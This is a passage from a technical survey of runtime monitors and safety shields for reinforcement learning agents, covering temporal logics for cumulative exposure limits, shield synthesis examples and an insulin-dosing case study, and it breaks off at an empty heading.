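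ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ 20 ∫Leak ≤ ℓ

Monitors for durations also existed. *Monitoring for a decidable fragment of MTL-∫*, by Pedro, Pereira and colleagues, presents one for a logic with a similar term, and *Runtime verification of autopilot systems using a fragment of MTL-∫* (2018) describes a framework for using such monitors on autopilots. Chen and colleagues mention in their own review of earlier work that Signal Convolution Logic can express cumulative time. Their contribution is a readable operator with an efficient monitor, which is useful even without the stronger claim.

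The gas burner's design also avoids counting altogether by using two simpler rules. A sensor closes the valve within one second of a leak, and the valve then stays shut for 30 seconds. Three one-second leaks therefore take at least 63 seconds, including the two gaps between them. Gas leaks for 4.8% of that time, and for no larger share of any other period of a minute or more, so the leaks never exceed the limit of one twentieth. A monitor for the two rules needs only a timer. But the rules also forbid some harmless behaviour, such as two half-second leaks ten seconds apart.

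### Rules that no LTL formula can state

Every limit above uses a fixed number. The rule "never more harms than benefits so far", where each step brings one harm or one benefit, does not, and no LTL formula can express it.

The reason is that a monitor for an LTL formula has finitely many states. Suppose a monitor for this rule had n states. A sequence can open with any number of benefits from 0 to n, which makes n + 1 openings, so two of them, with i and j benefits (i < j), must leave the monitor in the same state. If j harms then follow each opening, they break the rule after i benefits but not after j. The monitor reads the same steps from the same state in both cases, so it gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them.

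A program with an ordinary counter can monitor this rule very easily, even though LTL cannot express it. The program adds one for each benefit, subtracts one for each harm, and raises an alarm when the count drops below zero. The rule may not be a good one, though, because an agent could do a thousand benefits and then a thousand harms without raising the alarm. Capping the credit at, say, ten would prevent that. It would also limit the counter to a finite number of values, so LTL could express the rule.

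Checking a system before it runs is the difficult part. A program must take a model of the system and a formula and report whether every possible run satisfies the formula. This problem is decidable for LTL, meaning that some program always gives the right answer. Laroussinie and colleagues show that it remains decidable with fixed counts, though it can require far more memory. Formulas don't need the extra memory if each constraint uses only maximums or only minimums. Exposure limits, including the weighted noise rule, have this form.

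The problem becomes undecidable if a formula may compare two counts. The proof uses simple machines that have two counters and can add one, subtract one and test for zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no program can determine in general whether one of them will ever halt. Laroussinie and colleagues label the steps of a run "add", "subtract" and "treated as zero". A formula that compares the number of additions and subtractions can detect every run that miscounts. The formula "the run halts or miscounts" is then true of all runs exactly when the machine halts, so a program that could check it would solve the halting problem.

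Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, likewise show that no program can check every rule in LTL with running sums or running averages. But they find a smaller logic, without "until", in which checking stays possible. It can state that a system's output has been right at least 95% of the time so far and that its energy store never falls below zero. If each benefit counts as 1 and each harm as −1, "never more harms than benefits" has the same form as the energy rule, so a program can check it against a finite model.

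Rules that use "most of the time" are just as troublesome. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, 2020) adds an operator that means "in at least half of the steps so far". The problem is then undecidable even if "eventually" is the only other temporal operator. Restricting how the new operator can be negated makes the problem decidable again.

Boker and colleagues prove that checking remains decidable when full LTL is extended with a limit on the average over an infinite run, but such a limit doesn't capture cumulative harm. The average doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the run, so 40 years of constant noise would not break the limit if the infinite time afterwards were quiet. Averaging can also be built into the logic itself. In *Averaging in LTL*, Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel (2014) give each formula a numerical value and let operators average those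 values, but they prove that no program can compute the result in general, or even approximate it.

The second is discounting. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) scores formulas between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to later events. For the usual exponential discounts, checking whether a score reaches a threshold is no harder than checking a plain LTL formula, although some problems become undecidable once formulas can also average two scores. If each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9, relief that arrives after ten steps scores 0.35. Discounting works well for rules that require something to happen soon, but badly for limits on total exposure, because the operators take the most heavily weighted event instead of adding events up. With the same discount, "always quiet" scores 0.65 whether there is one loud step at step 10 or unbroken noise from step 10 onwards.

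### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A shield can enforce a fixed total the same way it enforces the in-a-row limit, by pairing each state of the process with what the monitor stores. Here the monitor stores the remaining allowance, and the shield blocks "press" when none is left. The automata of Laroussinie and colleagues already keep such a record. At each step they subtract what the run has used from the limit, and each remaining value is a separate state.

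Adding the budget multiplies the number of states. A workplace model with 20 states and a limit of 240 loud minutes grows to 20 × 241 = 4,820 states. A budget for each additional hazard multiplies the number again. The three time limits in the voltage standard, treated as simple totals of 16, 30 and 160 samples, would multiply the number of states by 17 × 31 × 161, or about 85,000.

For a single total, the shield can avoid most of this growth, because a larger remaining budget is never less safe than a smaller one. It is enough to store one number for each original state s: the smallest budget m(s) with which the run can continue safely, whatever the environment does. If c(s, a, s′) is the exposure from taking action a in state s and ending up in s′, then

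m(s) = min over a of max over s′ of [c(s, a, s′) + m(s′)]

With budget b, the shield allows action a if b − c(s, a, s′) ≥ m(s′) for every possible outcome s′. Suppose the worker has to go home at the end of the shift and the only way out involves two minutes of loud noise. Then m is 2 inside the building, and the shield blocks assignments to the press once only two minutes of the budget remain. For this workplace, the shield stores 20 numbers instead of 4,820 separate decisions. The agent still has to see the remaining budget to plan how to use it.

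Sliding windows are much harder for a shield because old exposure expires, so the shield must track when each loud step happened. "At most 2 in any 5" needs up to 11 memory states, as before. The same count for the 1.7 voltage limit gives about 10⁷⁹ states. A monitor can easily enforce this limit by storing the times of the last 16 samples above 1.7 and raising the alarm if another arrives less than a minute after the oldest. A shield that must work out in advance which states are safe cannot list 10⁷⁹ of them.

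One option is to replace the sliding window with fixed blocks and renew the budget at the start of each. For the 1.7 limit, a counter and a clock then need about ten million states. But this weakens the rule. If each block of five allows two loud steps, an agent can use the last two steps of one block and the first two of the next, making four loud steps in a row. Halving the budget prevents this, because a window can overlap at most two blocks. One loud step per block guarantees at most two in any five, though it also forbids some schedules that the original rule allows.

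### A limit on every run or on the average

In reinforcement learning, a common way to limit a total is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost cₜ at each step to the usual reward rₜ, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce. This looks like an exposure limit of d, but it restricts only the average.

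Suppose a worker makes 100 parts and is exposed to four hours of loud noise in a day at the press, but makes no parts and hears no loud noise in a day in the storeroom. Nobody can switch jobs during the day, and the limit is two hours of loud noise.

| Policy | Average parts per day | Loud hours in a day | Limit on every day | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the storeroom | 0 | 0 | kept | kept |
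| Toss a coin | 50 | 0 or 4 | broken on half the days | kept |
| Always the press | 100 | 4 | broken every day | broken |

A shield that enforces the limit every day allows only the storeroom. The best solution to the constrained process is the coin toss, which gives the worker twice the permitted exposure on half the days. A policy that keeps every run below d also keeps the average below d, but the reverse doesn't hold.

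How much this matters depends on who is exposed and how the harm builds up. If the agent tosses the coin each morning for the same worker, that worker gets about 500 loud hours in a 250-day year, usually between 435 and 565. Limiting the average is then reasonable if the damage depends only on the yearly total. If the agent instead tosses the coin once for each worker and keeps the result, half the workers get 1,000 loud hours a year and the others get none. The average is still two hours a day, so the constraint treats the two policies as equal.

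A limit on every run may be impossible to keep. If the press can jam with its siren on and the repair can take any length of time, no policy can guarantee a maximum exposure. The designer then has to limit either the average exposure or the probability that a run exceeds its budget. Limiting the probability is closer to what people usually mean by an exposure limit, but the remaining budget has to go back into the state, because the chance of exceeding the budget depends on how much the run has already used.

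## Shields that act before a delayed harm becomes unavoidable

A shield can easily enforce an exposure budget if the worker can leave the press at any moment. Delay makes enforcement harder, as in the cliff example from Alshiekh and colleagues, where the car has to brake long before the edge. Their example has no numbers, but adding some shows what a shield has to compute.

### The last moment to brake

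A car drives on a road divided into cells. At each step the agent raises the car's speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, and the car then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. The maximum speed is 3. A car at speed 3 that brakes as hard as it can moves 2 cells, then 1, then 0, so it needs three free cells in front of it.

To find the hopeless states, a program works backwards from the fall:

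1. Start a list of losing states with the fall itself.
2. Add every state in which all actions lead to a fall at the next step. Even a braking car moves one cell from speed 2 and two cells from speed 3. This adds speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with none or one.
3. Add every state in which all actions lead to something on the list. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking leaves the car at speed 2 with no free cells, and keeping the speed sends it over the edge.
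4. Repeat until the list stops growing. Here the next round adds nothing. With three free cells at speed 3, braking leads to speed 2 with one free cell, and from there the car can stop.

The shield permits an action if it leads to a state not on the list. For this road, the shield can be written as a small table listing the minimum number of free cells each action requires.

| Speed now | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
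|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | – |

At speed 3, the shield forces the car to brake once only five free cells are left. The car needs three cells to stop, and another step at full speed would use three of the five, leaving only two.

Suppose an agent without a shield keeps its speed at that point and then brakes as hard as it can. A monitor checks the rule G ¬fall, which means that a fall never occurs.

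| Step | Action | Speed | Free cells | Can the car still stop? | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 5 | yes | ? |
| 1 | keep speed | 3 | 2 | no | ? |
| 2 | brake | 2 | 0 | no | ? |
| 3 | brake | – | fallen | no | false |

The monitor is correct here, because the formula contains nothing about brakes and so after step 2 there are still traces in which the car never falls. A monitor that also used a world model could raise the alarm after step 1, but that would still be too late, because only a different action at step 1 would have saved the car. The check therefore has to come before the action.

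### From a formula to permitted actions

Alshiekh and colleagues carry out the same computation for any safety property in LTL. Their construction has five steps.

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton with a "broken" state, much like the monitor for the noise rule.
2. The designer writes a coarse model of the environment as a second automaton. It reads the agent's actions and some simplified observations, such as a water level rounded to the nearest litre, and rules out sequences that cannot happen. It needs no probabilities and no rewards, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do.
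3. The program pairs the states of the two automata and treats the result as a game. In each round the environment picks an observation and the agent's side picks an action. The agent's side loses if the rule's automaton reaches "broken".
4. The program works backwards from the losing states, as on the road. The states that remain form the winning region, from which the agent's side can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
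5. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to lead back into the winning region.

Their worked example is a hot water tank whose heater uses an amount of energy that depends on the water level. The agent has to learn which levels are cheap. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to one litre flows out each second, and between one and two litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. For closing, the formula is

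G((open ∧ X close) → (X X close ∧ X X X close))

The valve rule makes the limit on the water level a problem of delayed harm. If the agent closes the valve at 3 litres, it must keep it closed for three seconds, and the tank can run dry in that time. Closing is safe only at 4 litres or more, since 4 − 3 × 1 = 1. Opening is safe only at 93 litres or less, since 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. Both limits come from solving a game, not from the designer's specification. The game has 602 states: six states of the valve rule times 100 water levels, one losing state, and one state for observations that contradict the model.

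### Before or after the agent's choice

If a shield acts before the agent chooses, the learning algorithm must accept a list of permitted actions that changes from step to step. Könighofer and colleagues note that versions of several popular algorithms can do this.

A shield that checks each action after the agent chooses it works with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has stopped learning. The agent needs no information about the shield. But the designer has to decide which action the shield substitutes for an unsafe one, and what the agent should learn from an action it did not choose.

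In the basic version, the shield substitutes a fixed action, which can be any action the rule counts as safe. If the rule is incomplete, that action can still cause harm. For example, if braking and swerving both keep the car off the cliff, the shield may choose the one that hits a cyclist. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. This keeps the result closer to what the agent was trying to do, though the agent's ranking may not account for cyclists either.

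As for learning, suppose the agent proposes to keep its speed, the shield brakes instead and a reward arrives. The agent credits the reward to braking, because that is what happened. It can then treat its own proposal in two ways:

- It can record a penalty for keeping its speed. It will then tend to stop proposing this near the cliff, though nothing guarantees that it will.
- It can credit keeping its speed with the same reward. It may then learn that driving at the cliff at full speed works perfectly well, because something always brakes in time.

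The shield has to stay on after training in both cases. In the second, the car will be lost if someone removes the shield because they believe the agent has learned to drive safely.

### What the construction guarantees

If a run starts in the winning region and the environment does only what the model allows, the shielded run never breaks the rule and the agent always has at least one allowed action. Both guarantees hold from the first step of training, regardless of what the agent has learned.

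The shield's guarantees lapse when its model turns out to be wrong. The construction counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the agent's side, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. The shield therefore permits every action from then on. In the tank example, this would happen if the level ever rose by three litres in one second, which the model rules out. A real installation would need some fallback for that case.

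Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible for a given model. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and the observations so far, the action creates a chance of breaking the rule that no later choice can remove. A coarser model therefore leads to more blocking. The tank's shield blocks closing the valve at 3 litres even on a night when nobody draws water, because the model does not distinguish night from day.

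The third result concerns learning. The shield and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges with a shield. There are two conditions:

- The agent must see the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank, it has to know how long ago the valve last moved. This condition falls away for rules about single steps if the latest observation also reveals the state of the model.
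- The way the shield picks substitutes must not change over time.

The agent then converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less than the best unsafe one.

### What happened in the experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on five simulated tasks. In the 2018 conference version, they dropped the submarine game *Seaquest* and added a maze modelled on *Pacman*.

| Task | Rule | Time to build the shield | Result |
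|---|---|---|---|
| A robot visits regions of a 9×9 grid in a set order | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Faster learning; only unshielded robots had negative rewards |
| The same on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | Best path found only by a shielded robot that ranked three actions and received no penalties |
| A car drives clockwise round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes and faster learning; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
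| *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | not reported | No violations, and about the same score as without a shield |
| The hot water tank | The limits on level and valve described above | under 1 s | Same optimum as without a shield, reached much sooner |
| *Pacman* | No collision with the ghost | under 7 s | Maze cleared from the first episode onwards |

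The bomb rule has the same form as the limit on loud steps in a row, so this experiment directly tests one rule about time. The test isn't very informative, because the results are curves of reward per episode, which combine crashes, bombs and progress, and the conference version leaves the bombs out. The experiment does include a useful comparison with penalties, in which an unshielded robot that received a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, whereas the shielded robot did.

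A shield can work with a crude model. The car's shield detects only whether a wall is less than 60 pixels away on each side. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by 7.5 degrees, so a quarter turn takes 12 steps and brings it a little over 20 pixels closer to a wall straight ahead. A warning at 60 pixels leaves plenty of room to turn, and the shield needs neither the car's position nor a map.

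In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable instruments for all three. *Seaquest* was the only task in which shielding did not speed up learning. The earlier version of the paper concludes that shielding improved learning in most cases. The conference version replaces *Seaquest* with *Pacman* and concludes that shielding improved learning in every case.

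Later demonstrations show the same pattern. In one by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers a package while a second drone flies nearby, and the shield assumes that the second drone is trying to hit the first. Over 120,000 training steps, the agent without a shield eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but it had many collisions. The shielded agent had none and learned much sooner, probably because it only had to learn how to deliver the package, not how to avoid the other drone. Könighofer and colleagues warn, however, that a strict shield can keep an agent from discovering the best policy, because agents sometimes learn something useful from unsafe states.

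### How large a problem a shield can handle

The time the backward computation takes grows only in proportion to the number of states and transitions in the model. But models grow quickly, and rules about time make them grow faster.

In the cliff example, the state included the car's speed. If it included only the position, the shield would have to calculate the speed from two successive positions and the acceleration from three. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study limits on speed, acceleration and further rates of change. For a rule about k + 1 consecutive states, they prove that a shield needs to remember only the last k, and that some rules require all k. Their method covers any rule about a fixed number of consecutive steps, such as "at most 2 loud steps in any 5", where k = 4. A limit on the whole day's total is not such a rule.

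Tracking even a short history takes a lot of time and memory. A grid of 41 by 41 cells has 1,681 positions but about 4.75 billion sequences of three positions, although a car with limited speed can drive only a small share of them. For a three-level set of limits on this grid, the standard construction took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory. Storing one position fewer reduced this to 1.9 seconds and 0.2 gigabytes.

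Cano and colleagues save more computing time by solving the limits in order, starting with position and speed, and discarding states where breaking a limit is already unavoidable before they consider acceleration. On a much larger grid of about 65,000 positions, this took 24 seconds, while the other two methods exceeded the one-minute timeout. The speedup depends on the early limits excluding many states. When they let the car go faster and relaxed the limits, the early rounds excluded nothing and no method finished in time.

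Continuous quantities such as height or voltage need a further step, because a program cannot list infinitely many states. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides the range of each variable into cells and builds the shield for the cells. A second program then merges neighbouring cells that permit the same actions. In the main example, a player has to hit a bouncing ball often enough that it never comes to rest.

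| Model | Cells | Time to build the shield | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |
| Walk against the clock | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
| Bouncing ball, described by height and velocity | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| Bouncing ball, described by energy and velocity | 1,300 | 5 s | 79 |

The last two rows describe the same ball. With height and velocity as the variables, a coarser grid gave a shield that blocked too much, or no shield at all. With energy in place of height, about a thousandth of the cells was enough. This change of variable came from a person who understood the physics of a bouncing ball, not from an algorithm.

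This generality weakens the guarantee. For such systems, it is impossible in general to work out exactly which cells can follow which, so the tool simulates a few points from each cell and may miss a rare outcome. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested the finished shields on 10,000 runs each and saw no failures. At 99% confidence, the chance of failure is below about 0.05% per run. Whether that is low enough depends on what fails.

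Another option is to split the problem. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides an environment that the agent can only partly observe into smaller models and builds their shields in parallel.

### Who writes the model

Shields were also hard to integrate, which for years kept them out of most reinforcement learning projects. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the only available tool for environments with probabilities, Tempest, wrote its shields to a lookup table that users had to connect to their own software by hand. With the paper's new library, TempestPy, users need only three steps in an ordinary training script. They generate a model, compute the shield, and wrap the environment so that the agent sees only permitted actions.

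The first step is easy only in the grid worlds that come with the library, because the library generates their models automatically. For any other environment, the user has to describe it in a specialised modelling language, leave out whatever doesn't matter for safety, and write a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. Pranger and Könighofer consider this the main remaining barrier.

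They also say that their tool is limited to small state spaces because it stores every state separately, but Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. Both statements can be true if the billions refer to the full environment and the shield is computed from a much smaller model that keeps only what affects safety. In that case, the result again depends on whoever decides what affects safety.

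Pranger and Könighofer tested the library on two grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In one, an adversary patrols the grid. The shield allowed no risk of capture, and the agent soon reached its goal reliably, while an unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary. In the other, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping at each step. The shield cannot always rule out an accident there, so it blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold of 1% or 0.1%. The shielded agents had few accidents. The unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training, even though it earned a reasonable reward.

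Their introductory code example estimates the risk over the next 15 steps only. Such a horizon saves computation, but it has to be longer than the delay between action and harm. In the cliff example, suppose the car is at speed 3 with five free cells left. If it keeps its speed on this step, it falls at the third step. A shield with a two-step horizon rates the action as free of risk and permits it. One step later, the fall is within the shield's horizon, but nothing can prevent it. A 15-step horizon likewise misses any harm that takes 16 steps or more, such as hearing loss, which takes years to develop.

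### Rules that require an action by a deadline

Many rules about delayed harm require something to happen, such as a break for a worker or a fresh charge for a battery, whereas the rules so far only forbid things. Könighofer and colleagues explain why a requirement without a deadline, such as "the worker eventually gets a break", is hard for a shield to enforce. If the shield forces a break now, it may interrupt an agent that was about to grant one anyway. If it waits, the same reasoning applies at every later step, so it could wait forever. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that blocks actions that could trap the system in a loop that never reaches one of its goals. This keeps the break possible but doesn't set a time for it.

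A deadline removes the difficulty, because there is then a last moment at which the agent can still comply. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, calculate that moment directly, without a game. Suppose a robot has T steps left to reach a moving charger at distance D. The charger moves at most c per step, the robot at most u, and disturbances can slow the robot by up to d. The robot's spare time, if everything goes against it, is

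T − (D + c·T)/(u − d)

With 60 steps left, a distance of 30, c = 0.2, u = 1 and d = 0.2, the spare time is 60 − 42/0.8 = 7.5 steps. While spare time remains, the agent can move freely. As the spare time runs out, the shield makes the smallest change to the agent's movement that will still get the robot there in time. If the robot has several visits to make, the program orders them and acts on the one that leaves the least spare time.

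Yüksel and colleagues tested this in simulation with two STL rules, each over episodes of 300 steps. The first requires the robot to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps:

G[0, 210] F[0, 90](charger 1 ∨ charger 2)

The robot complied in 99.56% of cases during training. Compliance fell to 95.2% under the second rule, which adds two randomly moving targets, each with its own time window and a stay of 10 steps. Under both rules, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained agent because it had to keep leaving the area where it collected its reward.

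These figures are high for an agent that is still learning, but Yüksel and colleagues intended the rule to be a hard constraint. About one case in twenty broke the second rule, and most failures were late arrivals. When the robot cannot move fast enough to meet the condition, the program relaxes it, and a theorem bounds the delay in terms of how much the condition was relaxed. This bound offers some reassurance if the robot still has a little charge left, but none if the harm is done once the deadline passes.

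The method also assumes that the robot has no momentum and can immediately move in any direction. This is not true of the car at the cliff. For such vehicles, the formula would have to include the time needed to turn or stop. Yüksel and colleagues leave a full treatment to future work.

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) put a shield on an agent that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16. The aircraft must stay within a tolerance of its commanded speed during the last seconds of a one-minute flight. The shield predicts the speed a few steps ahead, adds a margin that covered 70% of past prediction errors, and picks a throttle setting that should keep the speed within the tolerance. They compared it with using no shield and with a simpler shield that only limits how fast the throttle can change.

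In normal conditions, the bare agent, the simple shield and the predictive shield all met the requirement every time. In the hardest test, with noise, delays, a different aerodynamic model and a mid-flight change of target speed, the bare agent succeeded in 12 of 20 flights, the simple shield in 15 and the predictive shield in 19. The predictive shield's improvement over the bare agent is probably real, but with 20 flights each, its lead over the simple shield could be due to chance.

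The predictive shield predicts only six steps ahead, or 0.6 seconds. In a test under normal conditions, the aircraft took 2.3 to 6.3 seconds to settle at a new speed, depending on the controller. If the speed is wrong two seconds before the final window opens, it may already be too late to correct it, but a 0.6-second forecast is too short to show this.

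## An insulin-dosing agent under two kinds of shield

Insulin lowers blood glucose over several hours, so a dose can do harm long after it is given. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin and rely on injections or a pump. They usually aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Low glucose can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, while high glucose damages the eyes and other tissue, mostly over years.

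The delay makes it easy to take a second dose too soon. Someone who sees a high reading may take a dose, find an hour later that their glucose is still high, and take another while the first is still working. The doses overlap, which is known as insulin stacking, and glucose falls too far. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* lists stacking as a common cause of low glucose, especially for people whose sensors show them every fluctuation. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that worries about stacking have limited the use of such sensors in hospitals.

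The obvious rule is not to give more insulin while earlier doses are still working. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses simulated patients to compare two shields meant to prevent harm from overlapping doses.

### The simulator and the policies

The simulator has 30 virtual patients, split equally among children, adolescents and adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one. In type 2, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend an insulin dose, a meal, both or neither. Its observations include a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active from earlier doses, the food not yet absorbed and the next scheduled meal, but not the patient's sensitivity to insulin.

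Much as a careful patient would, the simulator rejects any dose recommended within 60 minutes of the last one, when glucose is below 70, or after the eighth dose of the day. Every run therefore already included one version of the dosing rule, a waiting time between doses.

The reward also takes some account of delay. For each action, a simple model forecasts the next two hours with and without it, and the main part of the reward is

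Σ_{k=1..24} [risk at step k without the action − risk at step k with it]

where each step lasts five minutes. A dose that would cause low glucose within two hours therefore lowers the reward immediately. If glucose falls too low only in the third hour, this sum misses it.

Kwon and colleagues trained agents with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CPO, RCPO, FOCOPS, PCPO, CRPO and CUP), all of which limit a total cost on average, as in a constrained Markov decision process. They used each algorithm with three kinds of diabetes and three age groups, for 72 settings in all. In each setting, the agent practised on only one virtual patient, because real data on individuals are scarce. It practised for the equivalent of nearly 48 years, then treated nine new patients for a week each without further training.

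They report four clinical measures:

- Time in range is the percentage of time with glucose between 70 and 180.
- Low and high events are the frequencies of glucose below 70 and above 180.
- The risk index gives each glucose value G a score of 10·f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509·(ln(G)^1.084 − 5.381), and averages the scores. A reading of 50 counts about as much as one of 250, since both score roughly 22.
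- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean.

*Time in Range as a Marker of Concurrent Glycemic and Lipid Improvement* gives the usual targets for adults: more than 70% of time in range, less than 4% below it, and a coefficient of variation under 36%. The event rates are hard to compare with these targets because Kwon and colleagues give them as percentages without explaining how they count an event, and the rates and the time in range don't add up to 100%.

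Seven of the eight algorithms kept their training patients in range 83 to 89% of the time, but new patients only 74 to 78% of the time. The eighth, PCPO, kept even its training patients in range only 37% of the time. Some loss is unsurprising after training on one patient, but the study didn't train any agents on several patients, so we can't tell how much a more varied training set would have helped.

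### A shield that reacts and a shield that forecasts

The rule-based shield imitates safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It uses only current values:

- If glucose is below 70, it makes the patient eat rescue carbohydrates, such as 15 grams, and blocks insulin.
- If glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks insulin.
- If glucose is above 250 and less than 2 units of insulin are still active, it forces a correction dose.

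The forecasting shield works as follows.

1. It reads the current glucose. Below 60, it pushes the agent towards rescue carbohydrates and away from insulin. Between 60 and 80, it makes no forecasts. From 80 upwards, it continues with the steps below.
2. It takes the few insulin doses that the policy is most likely to choose and pairs each with every possible meal size.
3. For each pair, a neural network predicts glucose over a fixed period, which in the main test of its accuracy was two hours. The network combines several learned glucose curves, using weights fitted to the patient's recent data, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining.
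4. The shield flags a pair if the lowest predicted value is below 80, or if the highest is above a threshold set somewhat under 180.
5. It lowers the probability of every flagged pair, and the agent chooses from the adjusted probabilities.

In symbols, the shielded policy is

π_shielded(a | s) = softmax(log π(a | s) + M(s, a))

where M is a penalty of −5, −10 or −15 for a flagged action and 0 for any other. Kwon and colleagues chose the size of the penalty separately for each algorithm, using validation data. If the shield flags nothing, the policy's probabilities stay as they were.

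The forecasting shield also has a fixed rule that penalises all but the two lowest dose levels whenever glucose is between 70 and 180, whatever the forecast. Some of the shield's benefit may come from this rule, but Kwon and colleagues do not test the forecasts without it.

### What each shield changed

The table gives the results for policies trained with PPO-Lag, which increases the penalty on cost while the cost exceeds its limit. The results cover only new patients and combine the three age groups.

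| Diabetes | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | none | 78.72% | 13.33% | 1.99% | 5.49 |
| Type 1 | rule-based | 73.15% | 3.47% | 14.17% | 9.35 |
| Type 1 | forecasting | 85.81% | 4.04% | 2.39% | 3.90 |
| Type 2, pump | none | 80.06% | 6.19% | 2.39% | 4.85 |
| Type 2, pump | rule-based | 72.57% | 3.73% | 10.42% | 8.23 |
| Type 2, pump | forecasting | 93.63% | 2.97% | 1.10% | 2.53 |
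| Type 2, no pump | none | 77.55% | 17.44% | 0.29% | 5.97 |
| Type 2, no pump | rule-based | 76.82% | 4.19% | 8.64% | 7.15 |
| Type 2, no pump | forecasting | 81.75% | 9.36% | 1.79% | 4.94 |

In type 1 diabetes, the rule-based shield cut low events by about three quarters but made high events seven times as common. The forecasting shield cut low events by 70%, while high events rose from 1.99% to 2.39%, which is within the variation between the three training runs.

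For high events in type 1, the paper's discussion compares PPO-Lag's 14.17% under the rule-based shield with 0.17% under the forecasting shield. But the 0.17% is from a different algorithm, CPO, which had only 0.34% without any shield and 7.11% with the rule-based one. PPO-Lag's figure under the forecasting shield is 2.39%, so that shield still does much better on high events.

Kwon and colleagues' tables show that in type 1, the forecasting shield reduced low events for all eight algorithms but slightly increased high events for four of them, although their text says both fell for every algorithm. The gains of 13 to 14 percentage points in time in range that they highlight for PPO-Lag and CPO apply only to type 2 with a pump. For type 1, they report an average gain of 6.08 points, which roughly matches their table if we leave out the two algorithms whose time in range fell. The average over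 all eight is 4.5 points.

The rule-based shield did better on low events alone, leaving fewer than the forecasting shield for all eight algorithms in type 1, for instance 1.83% against 5.52% for CPO. Which shield is safer therefore depends on how much worse a low is than a high. For adults in hospital, Olsen and colleagues recommend no time below 70 and accept up to 25% of time above 180, because low glucose is the main concern there. A hospital with those priorities might prefer the rule-based shield, even though it raised the risk index for all eight algorithms in type 1. For someone who uses the device for decades, the extra high glucose is itself a cumulative harm.

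Kwon and colleagues give two explanations for why the simple rules backfired. One is that the shield blocks insulin without regard to what will happen next, so glucose climbs. The other is that its forced corrections overshoot, which leads to low glucose, then forced eating, then high glucose again.

Forced eating may also have a stacking problem. Food takes time to raise glucose, and the simulator lifts its usual one-hour gap between meals when glucose is below 70. So the shield, as described, could force another 15 grams five minutes after the first, before the first has had much effect. Kwon and colleagues do not test this, but they report that their own shield tended to recommend rescue carbohydrates too often near the lower limit.

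The two shields differ in more than their use of forecasts. The rule-based shield forces eating at 70 instead of 60, can force the agent to give insulin, and lacks the penalty that Kwon and colleagues tuned for each algorithm. A version that only blocked insulin might have done better or worse, so the results show that this set of fixed rules worked badly but don't establish that every shield without forecasts would.

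The forecasting shield can only adjust the probabilities that the policy supplies, so it barely helped PCPO, whose type 1 patients stayed in range about 35% of the time with or without it. It also made the simulations 33 to 41 times slower, though this matters little when decisions are five minutes apart. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, the shield still raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 5.0 points, compared with 5.6 under full compliance. Those two figures are somewhat optimistic because Kwon and colleagues reported whichever penalty gave the best result.

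### What the forecasting shield does not guarantee

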